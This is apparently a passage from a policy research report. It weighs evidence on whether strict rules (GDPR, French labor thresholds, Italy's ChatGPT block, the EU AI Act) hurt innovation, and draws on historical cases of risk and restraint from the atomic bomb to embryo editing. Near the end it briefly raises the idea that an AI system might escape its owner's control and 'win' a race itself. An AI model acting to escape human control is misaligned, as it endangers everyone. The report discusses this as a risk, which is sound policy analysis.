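The race can also affect countries that aren't in it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and Abiri describes American pressure on allies to deregulate. If Britain drops a law because Washington pressed it to help American companies stay ahead of China, the rivalry between the United States and China has loosened rules in a country that has no chance of winning. Reynolds said that much of the race was about competition between those two countries.

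American pressure is a plausible explanation for Britain's delay, since the planned law would have mainly affected American developers. It is a weaker explanation for the EU's decisions to simplify paperwork for mid-sized companies and move machinery to separate rules, because the United States had little to gain from them. European manufacturers did stand to gain, and the fear of losing innovation is enough to explain those decisions, even without the race.

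## What cautious rules do to a country's AI industry and its later choices

Officials who relax AI rules for fear of losing innovation assume that strict rules drive companies and investors away. Economists have tested this assumption on older rules and found some real losses, though several of the best-known estimates are less reliable than they appear. The EU AI Act is harder to study because most of its duties are recent or postponed, so the best evidence comes from a privacy law, French labor rules and the four weeks in 2023 when Italy blocked ChatGPT.

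### Europe's privacy law and venture investment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect and use personal data. The EU enacted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without a rule from the change in places under it.

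The data run from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law, the monthly number of deals for EU ventures fell 26.1% relative to American ventures, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative fall was about 31% for ventures that depend heavily on data, 34% for early-stage deals and 30.3% for companies up to three years old. This pattern makes the law a more plausible cause, since the law should hurt data companies most, and young companies can least afford lawyers.

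The main threat to the estimate is that American ventures may have boomed for reasons unrelated to privacy. The estimate would also exaggerate Europe's loss if some deals moved to America. If each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would have 18% fewer deals than America (90 against 110), although it had lost only 10% of its own. The study also covers less than a year of enforcement. The effects were largest in the first six months, so some of the fall may have reflected temporary confusion about what the law required.

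Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, dealt with part of this problem by also comparing industries that rely more on personal data with those that rely less. This comparison counts only the extra loss in data-heavy industries, not any ground that European startups in general lost to American ones. They found a 19.2% relative decline in financing rounds that had American investors and no European ones. Established American investors also became less likely to lead a round or invest alone. This change could matter more than the lost money, because the lead investor evaluates the company and organizes the other investors. A boom limited to data-heavy American companies could still distort the result, but this is a much narrower objection.

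### The apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the missing apps would not all have failed. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

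This study has no comparison group. The GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding apps it didn't affect and mostly compared the store before and after the law. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing out its own store at the time. In December 2017 Google had announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing copycats and apps without privacy policies. On one day in March 2018, almost two months before enforcement began, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, where the GDPR applied just as much, had no similar drop.

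The Oxford researchers' objection is strong enough that the one-third figure shouldn't count as the effect of the law, but some of the loss was probably real. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These losses are smaller than the one-third figure suggests, but the survey missed developers who had left the business.

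### French companies with 49 employees

French labor law becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold.

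Companies of different sizes could differ for other reasons, so the researchers also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's exports rose. Companies usually innovate more when their market grows, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less, apparently because growing would have pushed them over that threshold.

Using an economic model, Aghion and colleagues estimated that, nationally, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The national estimate depends on the model much more than the drop below the threshold does. The loss was limited to incremental patents. A company that expects to pay the cost of crossing the threshold has a reason to try for an innovation big enough to justify it.

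### What carries over to AI

The GDPR is the closer precedent because AI companies also depend on data and investors in 2018 faced the same kind of uncertainty about enforcement that AI investors face now. But the GDPR affected almost every consumer startup and reduced what many could earn from advertising. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on certain uses and on the largest models, so a similar percentage loss would probably affect fewer companies.

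The French result is more useful for designing AI rules than for predicting their total cost. Many AI laws also have thresholds, including California's law on large frontier developers, and a developer might train a slightly smaller model to stay below one. This reduces the risk if the threshold tracks danger, but if it only tracks computing power or revenue, the developer may avoid the tests and build something just as dangerous.

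A rule on frontier AI can directly delay a company's most ambitious product, whereas a works council costs the same whatever the company invents. The French patents therefore do not show that safety rules do not affect radical innovation.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month after OpenAI responded to them. Because the block came suddenly, researchers could compare Italians with people in similar countries who still had access.

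*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) both studied programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing and developing code. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports that Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors studied share prices.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Result during the block |
|---|---|---|---|
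| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after it began | Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce anything in the first two days; experienced ones did slightly less routine work |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Productivity fell 6.4% and use of new programming languages fell 8.4% |
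| Savat | Italian companies in exposed industries and similar European stocks | The month of the block | Returns were 8.7% lower |

The two GitHub studies have conflicting results for beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to find and fix its mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' productivity gained the most from having it. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the length of the periods studied, since programming projects take longer than four days. However, a longer period also leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the results, and with only one affected country, neither study can fully rule out such effects. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first version, from April 2023, reported that output fell by about half in the first two business days, but the 2024 paper replaced that version.

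Many Italians could also bypass the block with a virtual private network (VPN), and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, still worked. Both studies therefore measure a partial loss of AI. A complete loss might have done more harm, and AI tools in late 2026 do far more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT did in 2023.

The fall in share prices is too large for lost output to explain. If a company is worth 20 years of its profits, losing all its profit for a month would reduce its value by only about 0.4%. A fall of 8.7% must reflect fear of longer restrictions or some other bad news for those industries. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, later provided a more convincing comparison. During the block, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same company.

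None of these studies shows what happens when a government attaches safety conditions to developing AI, because Italy took a finished product away from its users. But the episode is relevant to Britain's fear that it would lose access to frontier models if it passed a strict law. OpenAI answered Italy's complaints within weeks instead of abandoning the country. Britain might have less leverage, since Italy was enforcing a law that applies across the EU, and regulators in France, Germany and Spain were also discussing whether AI complied with it.

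### Early evidence on the AI Act

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses applications to the European Patent Office to test three sets of EU rules. Between 2016–2020 and 2021, AI patent applications grew by 97.9% in the EU, 78.6% in the United States and 102.3% in the rest of the world. Tomić and Dragičević see no sign that the AI Act suppressed innovation.

However, the Commission only proposed the Act in 2021. Lawmakers adopted it in 2024, and its first provisions applied in 2025. At most, the patents show how inventors reacted to a proposal, with one year of data. Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU," a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before 2021. AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU than in the synthetic one, but when they ran the same test on countries without the Act, gaps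 like this were common (*p* = 0.583). The EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research, which makes the effect of the rules even harder to isolate.

In their analysis of the GDPR, privacy-related patents grew more slowly in the EU (22.6%) than in the United States (47.4%). When they counted only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, the EU led by 70.9% to 44.2%. They treat these as higher-quality patents and conclude that the law mainly discouraged minor ones, which would match the French result. But a team from Paris, Munich and Milan counts as three countries, while a team spread across the United States counts as one, so growing cooperation within Europe could look like rising quality.

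Hiring doesn't suggest a collapse either. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that the median AI hiring index across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. Such an index is only a rough guide to how much AI work companies do.

Delayed products are the most visible downside of European rules. Google launched its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU until July. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones the following spring, about five months after American ones. In July 2024 Meta withheld its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because it wasn't sure how regulators would apply the GDPR. Meta still planned to launch in Britain,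 whose privacy law is nearly the same, so the uncertainty seems to have come more from the regulators than from the law's wording.

Neither Apple nor Meta was mainly objecting to the AI Act. Companies also have a reason to publicize delays they can blame on regulators, and on-time launches get little coverage. A fair measure would compare the launch dates of every major AI product in the EU, Britain and the United States. It should also count a possible benefit of delay, since a country that gets a product five months late can first see what goes wrong elsewhere.

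### Are rules the reason Europe is behind?

The law professor Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe would lag even with lighter rules. She blames a market still divided by national laws and languages, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and Europe's difficulty in attracting skilled people from abroad. The timing supports her argument, since American companies dominated search, smartphones and social media well before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

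Csernatoni (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, emphasizing fragmented markets, a lack of investors willing to take risks and dependence on foreign cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds about 2%. But Csernatoni also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not," discourages founders and investors. If so, even a rule that costs little to follow could deter them if they believe it costs a lot.

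Tomić and Dragičević used data from 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much each cause contributes to the gap between EU and American spending on research and development as a share of the economy. They estimate that regulation explains only 1.7% of the gap, while divided capital markets explain 51%, the smaller high-tech sector 48% and lower public research spending 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The result supports Bradford, but the measure of regulation is a general index of barriers to competition, which barely reflects privacy or AI rules. If digital rules had kept the high-tech sector small, the calculation would attribute that loss to the sector's size instead of regulation.

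The size of the investment gap offers a simpler way to reconcile the two sides. These are the 2025 figures from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, with approximate amounts per resident added:

| | Venture capital for AI companies | Share of world total | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $194.0 billion | 75% | $570 |
| European Union | $15.8 billion | 6% | $35 |
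| China | $13.9 billion | 5% | $10 |
| Britain | $13.8 billion | 5% | $200 |

Suppose European rules had reduced AI investment by 26.1%, the GDPR estimate for deals. Without the rules, the EU would have received $21.4 billion. The lost investment would be serious for European startups, but recovering it would close only 3% of the gap with the United States. Jia and colleagues could therefore be right about the GDPR while Bradford is right about why Europe lags. However, the calculation leaves out companies that never formed, one of which might have grown into a company like OpenAI.

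Britain attracts almost as much AI investment as the whole EU, but this is weak evidence for lighter AI rules. Three deals supplied about half of Britain's total, and Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so the privacy law can't explain the difference. A few deals can distort the European figures too. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* found that computing infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% of the total for EU members alone.

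China is the strongest evidence that strict rules or scarce venture capital need not keep a country from the frontier. It requires checks before many public launches and received less AI venture capital than the EU, yet its models trail America's by months. Chinese developers also draw on government funds and the profits of large technology companies, which venture capital figures mostly leave out.

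### Trust at home and influence abroad

Csernatoni argues that rules can help an industry by making customers trust it, but the evidence for this is thin. Csernatoni cites figures from a 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, which show that only 11% of EU companies used AI. By 2025 Eurostat put the share at 20% among companies with at least ten employees, ranging from 42% in Denmark to 5% in Romania. Both countries are subject to the AI Act and the GDPR, so these laws neither prevent wide use nor produce it. Differences in skills, wealth and industry seem to matter much more.

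The evidence on the GDPR is just as unclear. Janßen and colleagues found that apps collected less sensitive data after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Their model predicts a 31% fall in total app use, which suggests that developers lost more than they gained from any extra trust. But the Oxford researchers point out that downloads rose by about 16% between late 2017 and late 2018.

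European rules can also spread abroad, a process known as the Brussels effect. A company that must meet EU standards may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere. In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests that American developers could grow quickly under loose rules, find inexpensive ways to comply with European ones and then use those methods at home. Rajan calls this the ideal scenario but expects reality to be messier.

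The effect could be stronger for frontier safety than for privacy. A company can switch off one feature for Europeans, as Apple did, but it usually trains one model for all its customers. A test that the EU requires before release would also cover the model that Americans use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused, so the rules have reached some American developers. If this continued, European caution would lower risk elsewhere. In some of Gan's simulations, caution instead raised global risk by letting a rival catch up.

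Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warns that postponing parts of the AI Act would weaken the Brussels effect. That is plausible, but the EU didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which are the most likely to change what frontier developers do worldwide.

### Depending on other countries' models

None of these studies followed a government's later decisions about risk. Economists have measured some of the effects of rules on industry, but the claim that a changed industry then affects a government's choices is supported almost entirely by argument.

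Dependence on imports is probably the most important of these links. Stanford HAI counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from Europe. A country that imports its models can only accept them, refuse them or set conditions for their use. It can't decide how much safety research the developers do or when they pause training.

A country with no AI developer of its own also loses more by refusing a foreign model. Suppose a foreign model is worth 100 to a country if it works and 0 if it causes a disaster, while a safe but weaker domestic model is worth 80. The country should refuse the foreign model if the chance of disaster is above 20%. If it has no domestic model, and having no model at all is worth only 50, it should accept a risk of up to 50%. Strict rules that drove out the domestic developer would therefore have led the country to accept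 more risk later, even though it minds disaster as much as before.

That reasoning is sound, but it assumes that strict rules cause the dependence, which is doubtful. Britain and Japan have no binding law for frontier developers, yet they also rely on foreign models. Once a country depends on foreign models, the size of its market may matter more than its past rules, because developers are less willing to abandon a large market. Funcas suggests that the AI Act could even reduce dependence on American technology in the long run, but only if the EU also reforms its capital markets.

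### Fewer developers and a different lobby

The GDPR affected young companies most in relative terms, so strict rules could leave a country with fewer, larger developers. Rules that exempt small companies could instead lead to more, smaller developers, because they give companies a reason to stay small, as the French threshold suggests.

In AI, however, stricter rules haven't meant fewer developers. The United States has few frontier developers although its federal rules are light, and China has many although it controls public launches. The cost of computing is a more likely reason for concentration, at least in the United States. Worldwide, the five largest AI venture deals of 2025 raised nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the year's total.

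There is no evidence on whether having fewer developers would make a government more careful, only arguments. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer competitors usually reduces the danger. Regulators can also watch three companies more closely than thirty. But a government with one national champion might hesitate to stop it, and a flaw in that company's AI model would reach more people.

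Rajan argues that lobbying makes regulation too strict in Europe and too weak in the United States. Europe tends to regulate an industry while it is small, when older companies that fear it have the most influence. The United States tends to wait until the industry is rich enough to resist. On this view, early caution should make later caution easier, because it leaves fewer powerful companies to object.

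Europe doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Its AI industry is small, but American companies lobbied over the AI Act, and Csernatoni describes how a group of governments led by France won exemptions for national security. People can also cite a weak industry as an argument against the rules. In the report that helped prompt the Commission's digital package, Draghi blamed regulation for part of Europe's lag. If officials blame rules for a gap that mostly has other causes, strict rules could lose political support even when they do little economic harm. The United States doesn't fit neatly either, since California passed a frontier safety law even though the industry's richest companies are based there.

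### Testing and using models built elsewhere

A government with skilled testers can tell safer AI models from riskier ones. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and another has a 40% chance, but officials can't tell which is which, so they judge each by the average, 22.5%. A government that tolerates a 20% chance would refuse both models, and one that tolerates 30% would accept both. With a reliable test, either government would accept only the safer model.

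Strict laws don't automatically create this expertise. Britain built one of the best-known public testing institutes without a law on frontier AI. The EU can legally demand information from developers, but it still needs people who can interpret it. Nearby developers, such as Google DeepMind in London, also help because they train the people a public institute needs to hire. A rule that drove developers abroad could eventually make testing harder, but nobody has measured this effect.

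Finally, a country that avoids the dangers of developing frontier AI can still face the dangers of using it. Microsoft estimated that about 44% of working-age people in France used AI in late 2025, compared with 28% in the United States, although the United States builds far more of the leading models. Regulating developers in France would do little about a flaw in an American model that millions of French people already use. Rules on how AI is used could do more, but the EU has postponed most of them.

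People who depend on AI at work may have more to lose when it fails, but they may also be less willing to give it up, so heavy users won't necessarily demand more caution. Comparing Denmark and Romania would be a good test, since neither builds frontier models and both apply the AI Act, but Danish companies are about eight times as likely to use AI.

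## Historical cases of risk-taking and restraint under rivalry

AI competition is too recent to show how most of these choices turn out, but older technologies have a longer record. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their race model with the American atomic bomb program and the Soviet biological weapons program. People who think states can restrain themselves cite nuclear power, genetically modified crops and the editing of human embryos.

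### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air. The reaction would spread if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation.

Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) says the two decided that only further experiments could rule out ignition. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says the possibility of a German bomb convinced them to continue work while they tried to calculate the risk.

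Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, soon found it incredibly unlikely that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*), he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that physicists had settled the question before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. But at the time of the test, nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In October 1945, Teller wrote to a colleague that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be for later bombs, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

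In 1946, Teller and two others wrote up the full argument against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. They assumed that nitrogen fuses more easily than it probably does, and still found that hot air loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature they considered. Wiescher and Langanke describe how scientists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reaction and found it even less likely than the report had assumed.

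The physicists were right, but they could have overlooked something, and a calculation that a risk is small is only as reliable as the theory behind it. In 1954, for example, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had missed a reaction in one form of lithium.

Compton may have set an explicit limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. A 1959 magazine article reported that he would go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million, according to Nautilus, or one in three million, according to Horgan. Bethe said the interviewer had completely misunderstood Compton. If the higher figure is real, it is a rare example of a numerical risk tolerance for a global disaster. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

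The same article quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. On this account, even the fear of Hitler barely raised the risk of extinction that Compton would accept. But the story describes one physicist's tolerance and doesn't show that anyone in the government chose a limit.

### A race against a rival that had dropped out

Fear of a German bomb was the original reason for the American and British programs. In June 1942 Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German program, and that his warning helped his case for faster work. That summer the United States moved from research to production. At about the same time, Germany concluded that a bomb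 would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to build one soon.

The Allies learned this gradually:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was going nowhere.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he couldn't rely on this conclusion while any real doubt remained.
- In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
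- In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one in a reasonable time.

The United States tested the bomb at Trinity eight months after Goudsmit found that Germany had no atomic bomb, and ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Competition with Germany therefore helps explain why the United States started building the bomb, but not why it went on to test one.

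Only one scientist is known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had abandoned its bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls leaving at the end of 1944, once this was clear. The colleagues who stayed most often told him that they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Others hoped to end the war with Japan quickly or feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalls Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If so, the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the rival before Germany surrendered.

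The United States later accepted a similar danger without a close rival. In July 1946, when no other country had a bomb, it exploded one underwater in the Pacific. The estimated margin of safety was smaller underwater, because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen, and the Oak Ridge measurements were still years away. American officials expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually, but they had a large lead and still didn't wait for the measurements. This suggests that a close race wasn't the only reason for taking the risk.

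### The anthrax release in Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that usually affects livestock. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced the release to April 2. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone about 4 kilometers long, downwind of a military laboratory. Some lived elsewhere but had attended a military course nearby that began on April 2. From the start of the course to the first illnesses, the wind blew along the zone only on that first day. The August 2023 version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper misdates the outbreak to April 1982.

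Meselson and colleagues listed 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true figure is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated hospital records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it and that the machines then ran for hours. Staff had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance.

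Rivalry with the United States poorly explains the Soviet biological weapons program as a whole. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), it began in 1928, when no other country had one. Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, two years after the United States announced it was giving up biological weapons. In a race, a rival's withdrawal should reduce the pressure to take risks. The resulting weapons also couldn't reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

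Soviet leaders may not have believed that the Americans had stopped working on biological weapons. American agencies had fed the Soviet Union false information about secret weapons research, and for more than a year after the American withdrawal they kept claiming through a double agent that the work continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested this deception may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Soviet officials seem to have made more anthrax because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

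Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception didn't affect the decision to violate the treaty banning these weapons. Both accounts could be right if the false reports increased the amount of anthrax but didn't affect the decision to have a program. More anthrax would have created more chances for an accident, so rivalry may have contributed indirectly.

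There is no evidence that anyone at Sverdlovsk left the filter out to save time in an arms race. Laboratory leaks also happen without an arms race. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, and of the seven they study closely, only Sverdlovsk came from a weapons program. The Soviet Union's need to hide a banned program probably made the response worse, because officials blamed contaminated meat and denied that people had inhaled anthrax.

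### What the United States gave up in 1969

The United States showed restraint under rivalry when it abandoned biological weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how President Nixon ended offensive research in November 1969, while criticism of the American use of chemical agents in Vietnam was growing. The United States destroyed its stockpiles without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

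The Soviet Union formally accepted the same restraint when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing and producing these weapons. But American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspection from the British draft, and the Soviet Union went on to build a program with 40 to 50 facilities. Even a deadly accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, didn't give outsiders clear proof. Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation there, at first doubted the American explanation, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Independent scientists couldn't investigate in the city until 1992.

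The United States could accept the risk of being cheated because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government asked to give up its most important weapon would have more reason to insist on inspections.

### Nuclear power after the accidents

Several countries gave up nuclear power or stopped expanding it. Italians voted against it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and the last Italian reactors closed by 1990. Germany agreed on a gradual exit with its power companies in June 2001 and closed its last reactors in 2023, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026). The 2001 agreement came ten years before the Fukushima accident, so Fukushima can't have been the original reason.

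It is also unclear how much of the worldwide slowdown the accidents caused. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that about 20 new reactors started up each year in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but that the rate had fallen to four a year by 1991, five years after the accident. Since reactors take years to build, many of those missing in 1991 would have had to begin construction before the accident. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, notes that the number of new plants under construction had been falling since 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident in the United States.

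A working paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, finds that Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power, mainly by lengthening construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which suggests that energy companies as well as public fear influenced the result. The delays also kept older, less safe plants running longer. Restraint toward a technology can therefore increase risk, especially when an old reactor or a coal plant is used instead.

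While Germany phased out nuclear power, France kept most of its reactors, and China paused approvals after Fukushima but then built more reactors than any other country. This did little direct harm to Germany, because a Chinese reactor doesn't make German electricity less useful.

Caution about nuclear power spread across parts of Europe but is now receding. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) identifies Germany as the main open question. Euronews' *Jüngere Italiener unterstützen Atomkraft* (2026) reports that Italy's government is promoting a return to nuclear power, and SRF's *Von Finnland bis Japan* describes a debate over lifting Switzerland's ban on new plants. These governments could reverse course because they could still buy reactors decades later, but a country that paused in a race with a decisive winner might not be able to catch up.

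### Modified crops and edited embryos

The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2015 it let member states ban their cultivation, and more than half did. European farmers went without crops that resist insects or tolerate weedkillers, while American farmers now plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their soybean and maize land. Europe also lost some of its plant biotechnology industry. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its business in that field to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

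European caution spread partly through trade. Zambia refused genetically modified American maize during a food shortage in 2002, in part because it feared losing exports to Europe. Brazil and Argentina adopted modified crops anyway, and Europe imports their soybeans for animal feed. The EU therefore grows few of these crops but still uses them, much like a country that regulates AI developers but imports AI models. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

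Restraint has spread further for heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, although it could have treated his work as a national lead. Dozens of other countries also prohibit the practice, and since 2015 Congress has stopped American regulators from considering applications for trials.

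No country has overtaken the others by allowing heritable genome editing. However, its medical benefits are limited, since parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by screening embryos. Any advantage to a country would also take decades to appear. Several American startups began exploring embryo editing in 2025, so private competition may weaken countries' restraint.

### Grace's case against inevitability

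Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, used historical cases to argue that people shouldn't treat a technological race as inevitable. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, which are to build a safer machine first or to prevent or delay the dangerous one. Grace thinks that people concerned about AI have dismissed the second too quickly. Matuschak, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes her complaint that these people are extraordinarily ambitious about building AI but much less so about coordinating to slow it.

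Safety concerns have slowed many technologies of great economic value, including medical treatments, so money alone doesn't make development unstoppable. AI may also differ from an ordinary arms race, which one side can win by pulling ahead. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) suggests that the winner of an AI race could be the AI itself. In that case, a country that speeds up may be increasing its own chance of losing.

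Critics can object that none of the civilian technologies offered a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to dominate the rest. Germany, for example, could close its reactors without letting China dominate it. These cases therefore show that states can resist commercial competition, but not that they would give up a technology they thought would decide their survival.

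Biological weapons only partly answer the objection. They were military, but the United States had a stronger deterrent, and Emery-Xu and colleagues mention another reason for restraint, the high chance that such a weapon would infect its user. Germany did pass up nuclear weapons, which might have been decisive, but mainly because they seemed too difficult to build. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Hitler also disliked the idea of turning the earth into "a glowing star," but attributes the decision largely to logistics.

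The objection also assumes that AI would give its first owner a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, and an AI system that its owner couldn't control would offer no such advantage. Grace's historical examples are most useful if leaders come to share this doubt or to think they couldn't control the system. If leaders instead believe that the first owner would gain a decisive advantage, the atomic bomb is the closer precedent, even if that belief is wrong.

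### Which features AI shares

Four features could help explain why states held back in some of these cases but not in others.

| Technology | First-mover advantage | Visibility of harm | Who bears the harm | Could others check restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Very large, and leaders believed it | Ignition was only a calculation | Everyone, if the atmosphere ignited | Hardly, in wartime |
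| Biological weapons | Small for a state with nuclear weapons | Low, because states hid programs and accidents | Nearby residents, or many countries if a disease spreads | Not without inspections |
| Nuclear power | Mostly commercial | High after a major accident | Mainly the region, with some fallout abroad | Yes, reactors are large and easy to find |
| Modified crops | Commercial | Low, and no clear harm to health from approved crops | Mainly farmers and ecosystems | Mostly, by testing seeds and harvests |
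| Heritable genome editing | Small and slow to appear | High if an edited child becomes ill | The child and its descendants | Partly, because clinics can hide it |
| Frontier AI | Disputed, but many leaders think it is large | High for hacking, low for a disaster that hasn't happened | Users first, but potentially everyone | Partly, since data centers are visible but models are not |

Frontier AI resembles the atomic bomb in the two features that make restraint most difficult. Many leaders expect a large advantage from winning the race, and the worst danger is known only from arguments and calculations. The worst harm would also fall on everyone in both cases.

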